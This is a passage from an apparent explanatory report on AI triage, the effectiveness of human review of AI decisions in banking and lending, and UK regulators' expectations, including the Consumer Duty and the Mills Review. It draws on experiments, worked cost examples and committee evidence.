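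Those percentages partly reflect how coarse the scores are. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values, and no threshold short of full review met the requirement. Qwen 3.7 Plus was as accurate as MiniMax M3 and ranked its answers better, but it needed nearly twice as much review because its nearest available threshold overshot the target.

The study assumed, but didn't measure, that clinicians would be right 90% of the time. The results depend on this assumption, because GPT-5.4's policy would fail the target if reviewers were right less than about 80% of the time. A 76% target is also very low for a bank. At every confidence threshold examined, more than 10% of the verdicts accepted without review were wrong. With the costs in the worked example, a person should see every one of these cases.

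Results on financial material are no better, though the models were small. *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (Khanmohammadi, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with 8 to 27 billion parameters on questions about charts and documents. When asked to rate their own answers, the models gave a confidence above 0.8 to between 87% and 94% of their wrong ones. The researchers also tested trained probes, which are small classifiers that estimate confidence from a model's internal activity. They then calculated the share of answers a firm could accept without review if at most 5% of those accepted were wrong. For the best pairing of model and method in the detailed comparison, that share was 49.6% on one set of chart questions, about 10% on a broader set and on English documents, and zero on Chinese documents. These figures are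 optimistic because the researchers used the correct answers to set the cut-offs.

Training a separate confidence score can help a lot. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) fitted one to a single 2-billion-parameter model, mostly on questions whose answers appear in a given passage. At the standard cut-off, 76% of the right answers passed, and 95% of the answers that passed were right. With the model's own stated confidence, which took only eight values across 10,705 answers, almost every answer passed, including wrong ones. The trained score transferred only modestly to unfamiliar sets of questions, so a bank would have to fit and test one on its own cases.

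The two studies disagree about what is wrong with self-reported confidence. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that simple methods ranked answers competitively but were badly overconfident, and they conclude that only a calibrated score can support a threshold. Alves and Vermeersch found that a self-reported score was well calibrated but hardly ranked answers at all. Poor ranking is the more serious fault. A firm with enough checked cases can correct overconfidence by measuring how often answers at each score were right, but rescaling can't separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same score.

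Part of the problem may be that models overrate their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) collected confidence scores for all four options of multiple-choice questions, which should add up to 100%. The totals ranged from roughly 198% to 315% when the answer appeared as the model's own, and from 135% to 243% when it appeared as the user's.

A firm could instead let the model choose when to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on tasks that included predicting real loan approvals, and told them how accurate such predictions usually were. GPT-5-mini escalated half of its cases when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. Neither threshold is wrong in itself, but swapping one model for the other could drastically change a bank's review queue even if its policies stayed the same. The researchers also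 inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated without this information. GPT-5-mini's average estimate, 80%, was close to its true accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by 38 percentage points in one group of loan applications and overestimated it by 27 points in one group of online comments.

When an error cost four times as much as an escalation, GPT-5-mini made the cheaper choice 64.7% of the time. This rose to 87.1% when the prompt stated the costs and the model had more room to reason. A small model trained to work through the calculation got nearly every case right. This is less impressive than it sounds because the prompt contained the accuracy figure, and a bank that has this figure can compare it with a threshold in one line of ordinary code. Without the figure, the trained model made up its own estimates and scored about 84%.

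Results are more encouraging for systems that pass doubtful cases to a stronger model instead of a person. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), Jev, which Priest also tested, judged a set of AI answers and passed the least certain 10% to Claude Opus. Together they were right 90.7% of the time and cost 15% as much as Opus alone, which was right 91.7% of the time. A weaker first model had to send Opus 80% of the same set to come within a percentage point of its accuracy. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) found that, in exam marking, small models agreed with human markers much less often on the answers they were unsure about, as triage requires. The share they escalated ranged from 7% for Claude to 47% for GPT.

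The rule also applies when a second model does the checking, but c is much lower. Suppose each check costs 10p and the model catches half the errors. The threshold falls to 0.05%. Checking the 8,000 low-risk cases then costs £800 and prevents about 20 errors that would have cost £8,000 in total, not counting the cost of false alarms.

### Triage in financial firms

Banks have been triaging cases longest in money laundering monitoring, where software raises alerts and analysts investigate them. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) cites industry estimates that more than 95% of these alerts are false positives. That rate alone doesn't prove that the investigations are wasteful, though people often quote it as if it did. In the worked example, the AI was right in 95% of the middle group of cases, yet reviewing them cost £9,000 and returned £22,500. Whether an analyst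 should investigate an alert with a one-in-twenty chance of being genuine depends on the cost of a missed case, which is much harder to estimate for money laundering than for an overdraft fee.

There can still be more alerts than analysts can manage. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) assumes that each alert takes 20 minutes to review and that an analyst has six productive hours a day. At a million transactions a day, each extra alert per 10,000 transactions would then require between five and six more analysts. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy EY, Nordic banks expected the number of alerts to rise over the next two years.

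Better models can reduce the number of cases people have to review, but they can also miss suspicious ones. A model tested at the Norwegian bank DNB cut manual reviews by 51% and detected 80% of suspicious cases, missing one in five, according to *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review that takes the figures from a 2020 study. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system in live use that looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen funds. Compared with the old rules, the system raised monthly alerts from 211 to 302 and the share that proved genuine from 61% to 89%. Genuine alerts therefore rose from about 129 to 269 a month, while false ones fell from about 82 to 33. These figures don't include the mules that neither system flagged.

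Language models mostly have a supporting role in this work. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) proposes that a model gather evidence and recommend whether to escalate an alert, while investigators remain accountable for the outcome.

Insurers are at an earlier stage. The EU's insurance regulator, EIOPA, covered 347 insurers in its *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026). Nearly two-thirds of them use generative AI, but most are still at proof of concept. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026) describes a model that helps the employees who approve warranty claims. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) presents a prototype for reading claims files and lists when a confidence score should trigger human oversight as a question for future research.

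The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service (2026), which resolves disputes between customers and financial firms, told an FCA review that firms increasingly use AI to sort and route customers' cases, partly by analysing the sentiment of messages. This can speed up replies, but the ombudsman warned that rigid or opaque algorithms could filter out people with complex or unusual vulnerabilities. It wants firms to show evidence that their triage actively identifies vulnerable customers. It has so far received very few complaints about firms' use of AI, but this is only mildly reassuring because customers may not know when software has sent their message to the wrong queue.

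Customers' use of AI can also make review more expensive. The ombudsman estimates from a small sample that AI contributed to up to 35% of the responses to its initial assessments. Some professional representatives have replied to a provisional decision of six to eight pages with about 200 pages containing multiple inaccuracies. Firms also report receiving long complaints that contain invented material, but say this hasn't caused significant disruption so far. If the extra reading doubled the cost of a review from £6 to £12, the threshold in the worked example would rise from 2% to 4%, and a person would no longer review some complaints because other customers' complaints had become longer.

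Vulnerability should raise L, because the same £180 error does more damage to someone who has just lost their job. But only 42% of vulnerable customers have told their provider about their circumstances, according to FCA research reported in MoneyAge's *FCA encourages vulnerable customers to ‘open up’ to firms*, so triage that relies on a marker in the customer's file will miss many vulnerable customers.

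Sending every vulnerable customer to a person isn't a practical alternative. An April 2026 survey of 2,000 UK adults, described in The Payments Association's *How AI-powered banking tools are failing vulnerable customers*, classed 59% of them as vulnerable under the FCA's definition. The improvement this group most often asked for was easier access to a human, at 39%. Vulnerable adults were also more likely to leave a banking or payment task unfinished (17% against 5%). Lowering the threshold for human review won't help customers who give up before submitting a complaint, because their cases never enter the queue.

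## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

The worked example of triage used invented numbers, assuming that reviewers catch 75% of the errors they see and never change a right answer to a wrong one. In experiments, reviewers have improved some lending decisions and made others worse. The result seems to depend most on whether the reviewer has relevant information that the model lacks.

### Why a reviewer might miss an error

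Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It could explain why the complaints handler signed the overdraft letter although the second call record contradicted it. On that explanation, the handler had the time and the file, but the draft looked right and they didn't check. There are other possibilities:

- Time pressure: the handler would have opened the second record but had forty more letters to answer.
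- Missing information: the bank's software displayed only the first call.
- Fear of blame: the handler suspected a mistake, but anyone who changes a draft has to justify the change, while nobody questions a signature.

The bank needs to know which explanation is right, because a course on automation bias won't help a handler who can't see the record. The bank can't tell from the override rate, because if handlers change 1% of drafts, any of these problems could be the reason, or the model could be right 99% of the time.

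One cause of missed errors can also lead to another. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who attributed over-reliance on machines in aviation, medicine and the military to how people divide their attention. People were especially likely to skip an independent check when they had many other things to think about, so a backlog may cause automation bias as well as leaving reviewers less time. A model's good track record may have a similar effect. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders are starting to worry about employees who no longer notice the mistakes of a model that is usually right.

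Some reviewers have the opposite problem, called algorithm aversion. They tend to reject a machine's output even when it is better than their own judgement, so they catch some errors but also replace right answers with wrong ones.

### When review raises accuracy

Let a be the share of the AI's decisions that are right, f the share of its errors that reviewers fix, and s the share of its right answers that reviewers spoil by overriding them. Accuracy after review is

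a × (1 − s) + (1 − a) × f

which is higher than a only if the errors fixed outnumber the right answers spoiled:

(1 − a) × f > a × s

If an AI is right 98% of the time, and reviewers fix half its errors but wrongly override 2% of its right answers, review lowers accuracy from 98% to about 97%. In 10,000 cases, the reviewers fix 100 of the 200 errors but wrongly override 196 of the 9,800 right answers. Accuracy falls even though they are 25 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one, because right answers are 49 times as common. Review would improve accuracy only if they wrongly overrode less than about 1% of the right answers.

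The same reviewers would be very useful with a worse model:

| AI accuracy | Errors fixed per 10,000 cases | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,000 | 160 | 88.4% |
| 95% | 250 | 190 | 95.6% |
| 98% | 100 | 196 | 97.0% |
| 99.8% | 10 | 200 | 97.9% |

People would probably override a better model less often, so the last row may be too pessimistic. But they would have to be much more selective about which decisions they override for review to be worth having.

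This strengthens the case for triage. If the reviewers in the earlier example also changed 2% of right answers to wrong ones, they would fix 75 errors and introduce 8 among the 500 riskiest cases. Among the 8,000 safest, they would fix 30 and introduce 159. Reviewing all 10,000 cases would create more errors than it removed, even before counting the cost of the reviews.

The condition treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they often aren't. If a fraud analyst stops one £4,000 theft but needlessly causes five short delays, accuracy falls, yet the bank's customers may well be better off.

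### Reviewers who see the same data as the model

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist an AI that discriminated. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people working in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to lend to or hire. The applicants were real people who had already done a test task, and participants earned more if the person they chose had repaid more money or done more sums.

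One group decided alone. A second had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, participants followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. People who decided alone had tended to favour women. That tendency disappeared among those who used the fair AI, while those who used the generic AI discriminated against women.

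However, participants didn't follow either AI closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They earned no more than people without AI, although most would have earned significantly more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion, not automation bias. That seems right about how much advice people took, but they still took enough of the generic AI's advice to discriminate in a way that people deciding alone did not.

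The stakes were small, since participants in the banking role earned €4.40 on average. They also saw only six characteristics of each applicant and could not investigate further by checking a file or calling someone, as real reviewers sometimes can.

Human reviewers may add little to routine lending decisions. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied a large US car lender that randomly assigned about 2 million loan applications either to an algorithm or to human underwriters. Of the 140,000 loans that resulted, the algorithm's were 10.2% more profitable and defaulted 6.8% less often (a difference of 1.6 percentage points). The underwriters weren't reviewing the algorithm's decisions, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how many errors they would have caught. But it suggests that they could improve on the algorithm only if they were particularly good at spotting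 its mistakes.

Underwriters and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the underwriters did worse than the algorithm on riskier and more complex ones. A firm would naturally send those loans to a person, so reviewers can end up with the cases where they are least useful, unless they can find out something new about the applicant.

Some of the gap came from the underwriters' incentives. The lender had stricter rules for high-risk borrowers whose loan exceeded 125% of the car's value, and its underwriters were competing with other lenders for each loan. Jansen and colleagues found that underwriters made many risky loans just below the 125% line. After three years, the algorithm's loans in that range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans. Profit also measures success from the lender's point of view. The algorithm charged 0.44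 percentage points more interest on average, which is worse for borrowers.

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks could be combined. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

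The results depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both (an effect size of 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse (an effect size of 0.54). In one set of experiments, an AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people managed 55%, and the two together got 69%. For every 100 reviews, people changed four more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. In a bird classification task with the same interface and an equally accurate AI, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI's help.

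Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. This is plausible but untested, and the experiments varied enormously. Many used students or paid online workers. Using the better of two measured scores as the benchmark also sets it slightly too high, because the better score tends to be partly due to luck. I doubt this explains a gap of 0.54, but it could explain some of the overall shortfall.

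### Reviewers who know something the model doesn't

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran an experiment with 428 suppliers that sold to other businesses on credit and used a scoring company's recommended credit limits. Half the suppliers, chosen at random, got a slider for adjusting the limits to reflect their expertise and private information. Over the next two months, late payment fell 13% more in the portfolios of suppliers with the slider than in the control group's.

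The improvement came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model had little information. The slider made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private ones with social media accounts. Among customers that many suppliers were competing for, the slider made payment worse. Suppliers with the slider also won more orders, so they may have accepted some of that risk deliberately.

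Suppliers without the slider could sometimes depart from the recommendations too, so the experiment compares more discretion with less. The data are from 2018 and 2019, and a current model would probably have access to more information about the obscure companies. But the result is consistent with the idea that people help when they have their own source of information.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese lender where officers see an AI's recommendation, interview the applicant online for about half an hour and then decide. It compared the profit on 18,490 loans, approved by 24 officers in 2024, with an estimate of what the AI's terms would have earned. The officers raised profit by an average of 0.2% of the amount lent, but made about 43% of the loans less profitable.

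The officers did better when their notes recorded things the AI was unlikely to know. For example, their contribution was about 0.5 percentage points higher when they noted that relatives would help with repayments. But interviews also give officers a chance to do favours, and their contribution was about 1 point lower when the borrower came from the officer's home town. It was 0.7 points lower when the officer had approved fewer loans than colleagues.

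The average gain is the least reliable of these findings. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans, and the estimate assumes that borrowers would have been just as likely to default if the lender had followed the AI. The estimate therefore doesn't fully count the bad loans the AI would have avoided. The differences between loans are more convincing, since a flaw in the estimate would explain them only if it varied with home towns or family support.

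A reviewer can also be useful without catching any errors. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank to give customers investment advice either from an AI alone or from an AI with a human banker who had the final say. The banker's involvement did not reduce the quality of the advice. Customers were more likely to follow the advice when a banker was involved, especially on riskier decisions, and ended up better off. But the same persuasiveness would do harm if the advice were bad.

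### Errors in language model drafts

These lending experiments used models that produce scores, grades or recommended terms. A language model also gives the reviewer an argument, and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* suggests that the model's fluent explanations make its answers more credible. A reviewer would find it easier to doubt the overdraft letter if it said only "no agreement found: 71%".

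The closest experiments are in medicine. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that giving doctors a language model did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although the model alone scored higher than doctors using conventional resources. Much like the Joint Research Centre's participants, the doctors mostly failed to benefit from the better answers available to them.

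A 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested how wrong AI advice affects doctors' diagnoses. Its registration, *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, lists 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using language models. They worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions or ignore them. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free suggestions, according to the healthcare newsletter AI-Rx.

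If the whole difference came from the three faulty cases, accuracy on those was about 23 percentage points lower. That is a large effect, but it also means the doctors resisted much of the bad advice. The newsletter overstates the result by attributing the fall to using AI. Both groups had AI, so part of the gap could come from the loss of good advice rather than the harm done by bad advice. Separating the two would require a third group without AI.

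The doctors in this trial were too willing to accept bad advice, even though they had training and were free to reject it, whereas lending professionals in the Joint Research Centre's earlier experiment made too little use of good advice. A bank shouldn't assume that staff who distrust a credit score will be equally sceptical of a well-written letter.

The trial also had errors in half its cases, far more than a bank would tolerate. A complaints handler might see one serious error in 50 drafts, and psychologists have found that people miss more targets in visual searches when targets are rare. Real reviewers could therefore do worse than the trial suggests. But a bank's drafts may be easier to check than a diagnosis, because a handler can open the second call record.

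### How much reviewers disagree with one another

So far we have assumed an average reviewer with fixed values of f and s, but a customer gets one particular reviewer. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an exercise in which an insurance company's underwriters independently priced the same cases. The typical gap between two underwriters was 55% of their average price, whereas the company's executives had expected about 10%. With a gap of 55% and an average of £1,000, one underwriter would quote £725 and the other £1,275.

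Lenders also vary in the adjustments they make. In the slider experiment, Costello and colleagues compared suppliers' adjustments for the same customer in the same month, and found a standard deviation more than three times the average adjustment. They take this as evidence that suppliers had different private information, but inconsistent judgment could also produce that spread. The Joint Research Centre's participants had no private information, but Germans and Italians each preferred applicants of their own nationality.

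A bank can use disagreement between reviewers to work out their minimum error rate, even without knowing the right answers. If two reviewers independently make yes-or-no decisions on the same 200 cases and disagree about 40, one of them must be wrong each time. Their average error rate is therefore at least 10%, and it is higher if they sometimes make the same mistake. If the AI is right 98% of the time on similar cases, these reviewers should override it only for a specific reason, such as a document the AI wasn't given, rather than on judgement alone.

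### Whether weak review does harm

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), technology policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. The policies assume that people can detect and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but the evidence suggests that they often can't. The policies also make it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm, because having a person involved is reassuring. When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on the employee who approved the output, even though that employee had little control over the system.

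Green wrote about governments, but the argument also applies to banks. If a lender's model discriminates, the Joint Research Centre's results give little reason to think that having an underwriter check every refusal will correct the problem. The lender would do better to fix the model, but having an underwriter may make that less likely, because the lender can cite the checks as a safeguard.

Costello and Chen and their colleagues found that human reviewers improved outcomes when they had information the model lacked. A bank that removed its reviewers would lose this benefit. These results count against the claim that human review never works, but Green's argument doesn't depend on that claim. Green proposes that an organisation should have to justify using the algorithm at all, and show evidence that its form of oversight works, before it relies on either. A lender whose officers interview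 applicants might be able to show this, but I don't think a bank whose handlers sign forty drafts in an afternoon could.

Green's claim that oversight policies cause organisations to adopt worse systems is harder to establish than the rest of the argument. It's a plausible account of the incentives, but the experiments on reviewers measure decisions about individual cases, so they can't show what a bank would have bought or built without the policy.

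### Measures that researchers have tested

One way to help reviewers is to show them the model's reasons. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) had people evaluate loan applications with an algorithm, varying how much information they had and whether they could see its rationale. People and algorithm together did better than either alone. Lu told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that the gains came from a fairly small set of corrections, and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. Seeing the rationale didn't make people override much more often, but it helped them choose better, particularly when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other.

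In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang similarly found that evaluators at an Asian microloan company did significantly better when they had both a lot of information and the machine's explanations. The two papers share researchers and have similar designs, so they shouldn't count as fully independent confirmations. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect on average. These findings are compatible if explanations help only when the reviewer has enough information to check them. A language model's explanation may be even less useful, since it can be persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer.

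Another measure is to make reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos ran an experiment with 199 participants to test this and two other ways of making people think first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than simple explanations did, but participants liked them less.

If a reviewer judges each case before seeing the AI's answer, the bank still has to decide whose answer to use when they disagree. Suppose the AI is right 98% of the time, the reviewer is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, they will disagree about 1,160 times, and the AI will be right in 980 of those. Always siding with the reviewer would correct 180 errors but introduce 980. A second person could instead investigate the disagreements and have a chance of correcting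 nearly all of the AI's 200 errors, since 180 of them are in that group. But the first reviewer still has to judge all 10,000 cases from scratch, which is most of the work the AI was supposed to save.

A bank could measure how well handlers catch errors by adding drafts with known mistakes to their queues and stopping those drafts before they reached a customer. Airport security software does something similar when it inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags to test screeners and keep them alert. If handlers caught 60 out of 100 planted errors, the bank would know that f was probably between 50% and 70% for that kind of error. It should also plant drafts known to be correct, because otherwise it would learn nothing about s and might reward people for overriding everything. The results depend on which mistakes the bank plants. If it plants only spelling errors, it won't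 learn whether anyone opens the call records.

The evidence for workload limits is less direct. Chen and colleagues found that loan officers contributed less at peak hours and on working days around national holidays, which they attribute to mental fatigue. Their measures of fatigue and of distrust in the AI were associated with losses of 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points of the amount lent, compared with an average gain of 0.2 points. A daily cap on cases therefore seems sensible, but the lender didn't test one, and busy periods may also bring different applicants.

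In July 2024 the lender began to explicitly consider the quality of the loans its officers approved, including defaults, when judging their performance. Previously, the number of loans had mattered most. After the change, officers' private information added more to profit, and home-town ties and pressure to approve loans did less damage. Fatigue and distrust of the AI did more damage, perhaps because officers who would have to answer for a default were more inclined to second-guess the AI. This was a before-and-after comparison at one company, so something else may have changed at the same time.

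## What financial regulators expect of firms

UK financial regulation requires a named senior manager to answer for the system that makes decisions, but it does not generally require a person to be involved in each one. Regulators judge the firm largely by what happens to customers. A bank may still need employees to look at individual cases when it can't get acceptable results any other way, but regulators mostly leave the bank to decide when that is necessary.

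The UK has no regulations specific to AI, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, so three older sets of rules mainly govern how financial firms use it: the Senior Managers Regime, the Consumer Duty and the model risk principles. Each covers a different aspect of the same event, such as the weekend account freeze that caused a bank customer to lose a flat.

### The frozen account under UK rules

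The Senior Managers Regime makes named individuals personally responsible for parts of a firm's business, and a formal statement records what each person covers. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can take action against a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. David Geale, the FCA's head of payments and digital finance, told MPs in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that somebody is always "on the hook" for the technology a firm deploys. That could be the chief executive, the chief risk officer or the head of the business unit.

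No senior manager would have seen the £4,000 payment, and regulators don't expect one to. Investigators would look at choices the bank made months earlier. They would ask who decided that a high score should freeze the whole account when the software could have held one payment, whether the manager knew that Friday night's alerts waited until Monday, and whether anyone had reported how many frozen customers turned out to be genuine. A manager who had asked for those figures, and paid for weekend cover when they looked bad, would have a good defence even though this customer lost the flat. A manager who had never asked for them would be in a weaker position, however accurate the model was.

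The Consumer Duty requires firms to work towards good outcomes for retail customers and avoid causing them foreseeable harm. It covers product design, price, customer understanding and support. Wrongful account freezes are foreseeable because any fraud model will flag some genuine customers, and the bank can count them. Suppose a bank freezes 500 accounts in a typical weekend, and 300 belong to genuine customers who wait an average of 40 hours to regain access. The bank would have to explain why it couldn't leave their cards working or bring in an analyst on Saturday. It could reply that the other 200 freezes stopped thefts that would also have harmed customers.

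Of the three sets of rules, the Duty comes closest to requiring human involvement. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance commissioned by the FCA's board, notes that firms may still need people for complex or sensitive problems. Here, that means someone who can help the customer once the account is frozen. Waiting for a person to approve each freeze could let the money leave the account first.

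The Prudential Regulation Authority's 2023 model risk principles cover the fraud model itself. A bank has to keep an inventory of its models, rank them by importance, have people independent of the developers test them, and keep monitoring them in use. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, says the principles are not specific to any technology but deliberately include factors relevant to AI. The principles apply only to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital, so many smaller lenders fall outside them.

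Under these principles, the bank's testers would check whether the fraud model scores late payments to new recipients accurately and whether its performance declines as criminals change their methods. The model could pass every test. If 40% of payments with this score are fraudulent, as the model predicts, the score is accurate, and the customer lost the weekend because of how the bank acted on it. The freeze could therefore satisfy the model risk principles but still breach the Consumer Duty.

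### The Treasury Committee's criticism

The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the financial regulators, doubted that these rules were enough on their own. Its report *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published in January, concluded that the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority were not doing enough about the risks of AI, and accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach. The committee called for AI-specific stress tests and wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026, which would bring their services to financial firms under direct oversight. It also wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the same date on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what senior managers have to do.

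The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, raised the MPs' concern at the October 2025 hearing when she asked whether the FCA would notice a rogue piece of data that corrupted a firm's model. Geale said that it would not, but that the FCA would look at the results and, if they were wrong, expect the firm to put things right for customers and then trace the cause. Under this outcomes-based supervision, some customers have to get a bad outcome before the regulator can see the problem.

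In her reply to the committee, dated 1 April 2026, Breeden rejected the "wait and see" charge. She cited the 2023 principles, which the Bank intended to build on during 2026, and said that AI was among the year's supervisory priorities. She also listed a discussion paper, a regular survey of firms, a consortium with industry, several roundtables and a programme of scenario analysis. Most of these are ways of gathering information, so they are better evidence that the Bank is paying attention than that it has acted. Breeden said the Bank continues to review whether AI needs further guardrails.

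The letter is mainly about financial stability, which is the Bank's job, and Breeden does not discuss when a customer's case should reach a person. That question is more a matter for the FCA. In its reply, the FCA pointed to 2024 guidance on how the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime apply to AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). In July the FCA promised to publish material on good and poor practice later in the year.

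### What the Mills Review found

The Mills Review came out on 6 July 2026. Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, drew on 140 written submissions and concluded that the existing framework is sound but will come under strain as AI does more. The review describes five roles a person can have and judges how well each set of rules works at each stage:

| Person's role | What the AI does | Senior Managers Regime | Consumer Duty |
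|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps with a task on request | Works | Works |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts with the person | Works | Works |
| Consultant | Recommends, and the person decides | Works, but the person may need to challenge the AI effectively | Works, with questions about fair value |
| Approver | Prepares actions for the person to authorise | Oversight gets harder | Consent and understanding get harder to show |
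| Observer | Acts within set limits while the person monitors | Pressure point | Pressure point |

At the observer stage, a named manager is still accountable, but accountability is harder to exercise because the AI model may have changed since the bank tested it, or part of it may belong to a supplier. A manager who can't reconstruct why the system acted will struggle to show that they controlled it. No firm asked Mills to change the accountability model, though firms wanted clearer guidance on what counts as reasonable steps. Their support is weak evidence that the rules protect customers, since firms have an interest in rules that let them choose their own methods.

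The frozen account is already close to the last of Mills's stages, since the software acts within limits that the bank set and a person reviews the decision afterwards. Mills presents the later stages mostly as something firms are moving towards. The designer's credit card refusal fits the stages less well. Mills distinguishes automation from autonomy, and argues that adding AI to an already automatic loan assessment has little effect on autonomy because the person's role hasn't changed. That is a fair account of what AI has changed, but a firm that tracked only growing autonomy could overlook decisions that no person has examined for years.

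In the review, Mills argues that saying a person remains "in the loop" will not be enough. Firms need to decide what the person should do, what information they get, when they can step in and how the firm records their challenge. The complaints handler who signed the overdraft letter would lack the necessary information if the bank's software showed only one of the two calls.

Mills recommends that the FCA track how far firms hand over decisions to AI, clarify how existing rules apply and expect stronger evidence that controls work. The FCA's board has to decide whether to do so. In the meantime, Kirk, Toms and colleagues (2026) suggest in *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* that firms map how much autonomy their systems already have. This is sensible advice for any bank that would struggle to place the frozen account in the table.

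### A person in each case, or a person answerable for all of them

Some people think consequential cases need individual human attention, and the Mills review leans that way for certain kinds of work. It expects firms to automate routine, reversible tasks from end to end, while complex complaints, disputed transactions and possible frauds are more likely to need a person's approval or review. The case for human review is strongest when a mistake is hard to undo or the facts are missing from the data. For example, the tenant could have shown an analyst a signed lease on Friday night, but the fraud model couldn't take it as an input.

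Other officials consider overall accountability more important than having a human in the loop. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, held this view. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, also chairs the Board, so their agreement is less striking than it would be between unconnected institutions.

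Tom Mutton, a director at the Bank, had made a similar argument at the Treasury Committee's October hearing. "We cannot check every position in a trading book," he said, but supervisors can check the framework around it. He wanted to scale up that approach for AI. He argued that no approach will eliminate errors, so firms and regulators also have to plan how to limit the damage and recover.

There are good reasons for this view. Experiments give little reason to expect a reviewer with no extra information to catch most errors. Releasing one frozen account also does nothing for the next customer, whereas the manager responsible for fraud controls can change the threshold for everyone. Clear accountability for senior managers also makes it harder for a bank to blame the junior employee who approved a bad output.

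The comparison with a trading book has limits, though. Mutton was describing how supervisors oversee banks, and banks still have traders and risk staff who look at individual positions. Losses in a trading book also fall on the bank, which can offset them with gains elsewhere, whereas a tenant who loses a flat gets nothing from other customers' payments going through quickly.

Accountability also works by making managers worry that they might face consequences later, and that worry has to be realistic. Fining a manager two years after the event doesn't give the tenant the flat. Managers can take sensible precautions only with systems they understand, but Mutton told the committee that only 34% of management felt they fully understood the complexities of the models their firms used.

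The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one is about who looks at the case and the other is about who bears the consequences of a wrong decision. A senior manager answerable for fraud controls may well conclude that an analyst should see every frozen account within an hour. The two sides disagree about who gets to decide which cases are consequential. If the firm decides, it may give too little weight to customers' losses, like the firm in the triage example that stopped reviewing cases because it counted only £80 of each £400 error. The Consumer Duty is supposed to correct this by making the customer's loss the firm's concern. How well it does so depends on whether the firm, or the FCA, can see the loss.

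### Controls that work without reading every case

The FCA relies most on outcome testing. Geale said that a firm should know what results to expect for a product's intended customers, test whether those customers get those results, and be able to show the evidence. The method works for any technology and doesn't require the supervisor to understand the code.

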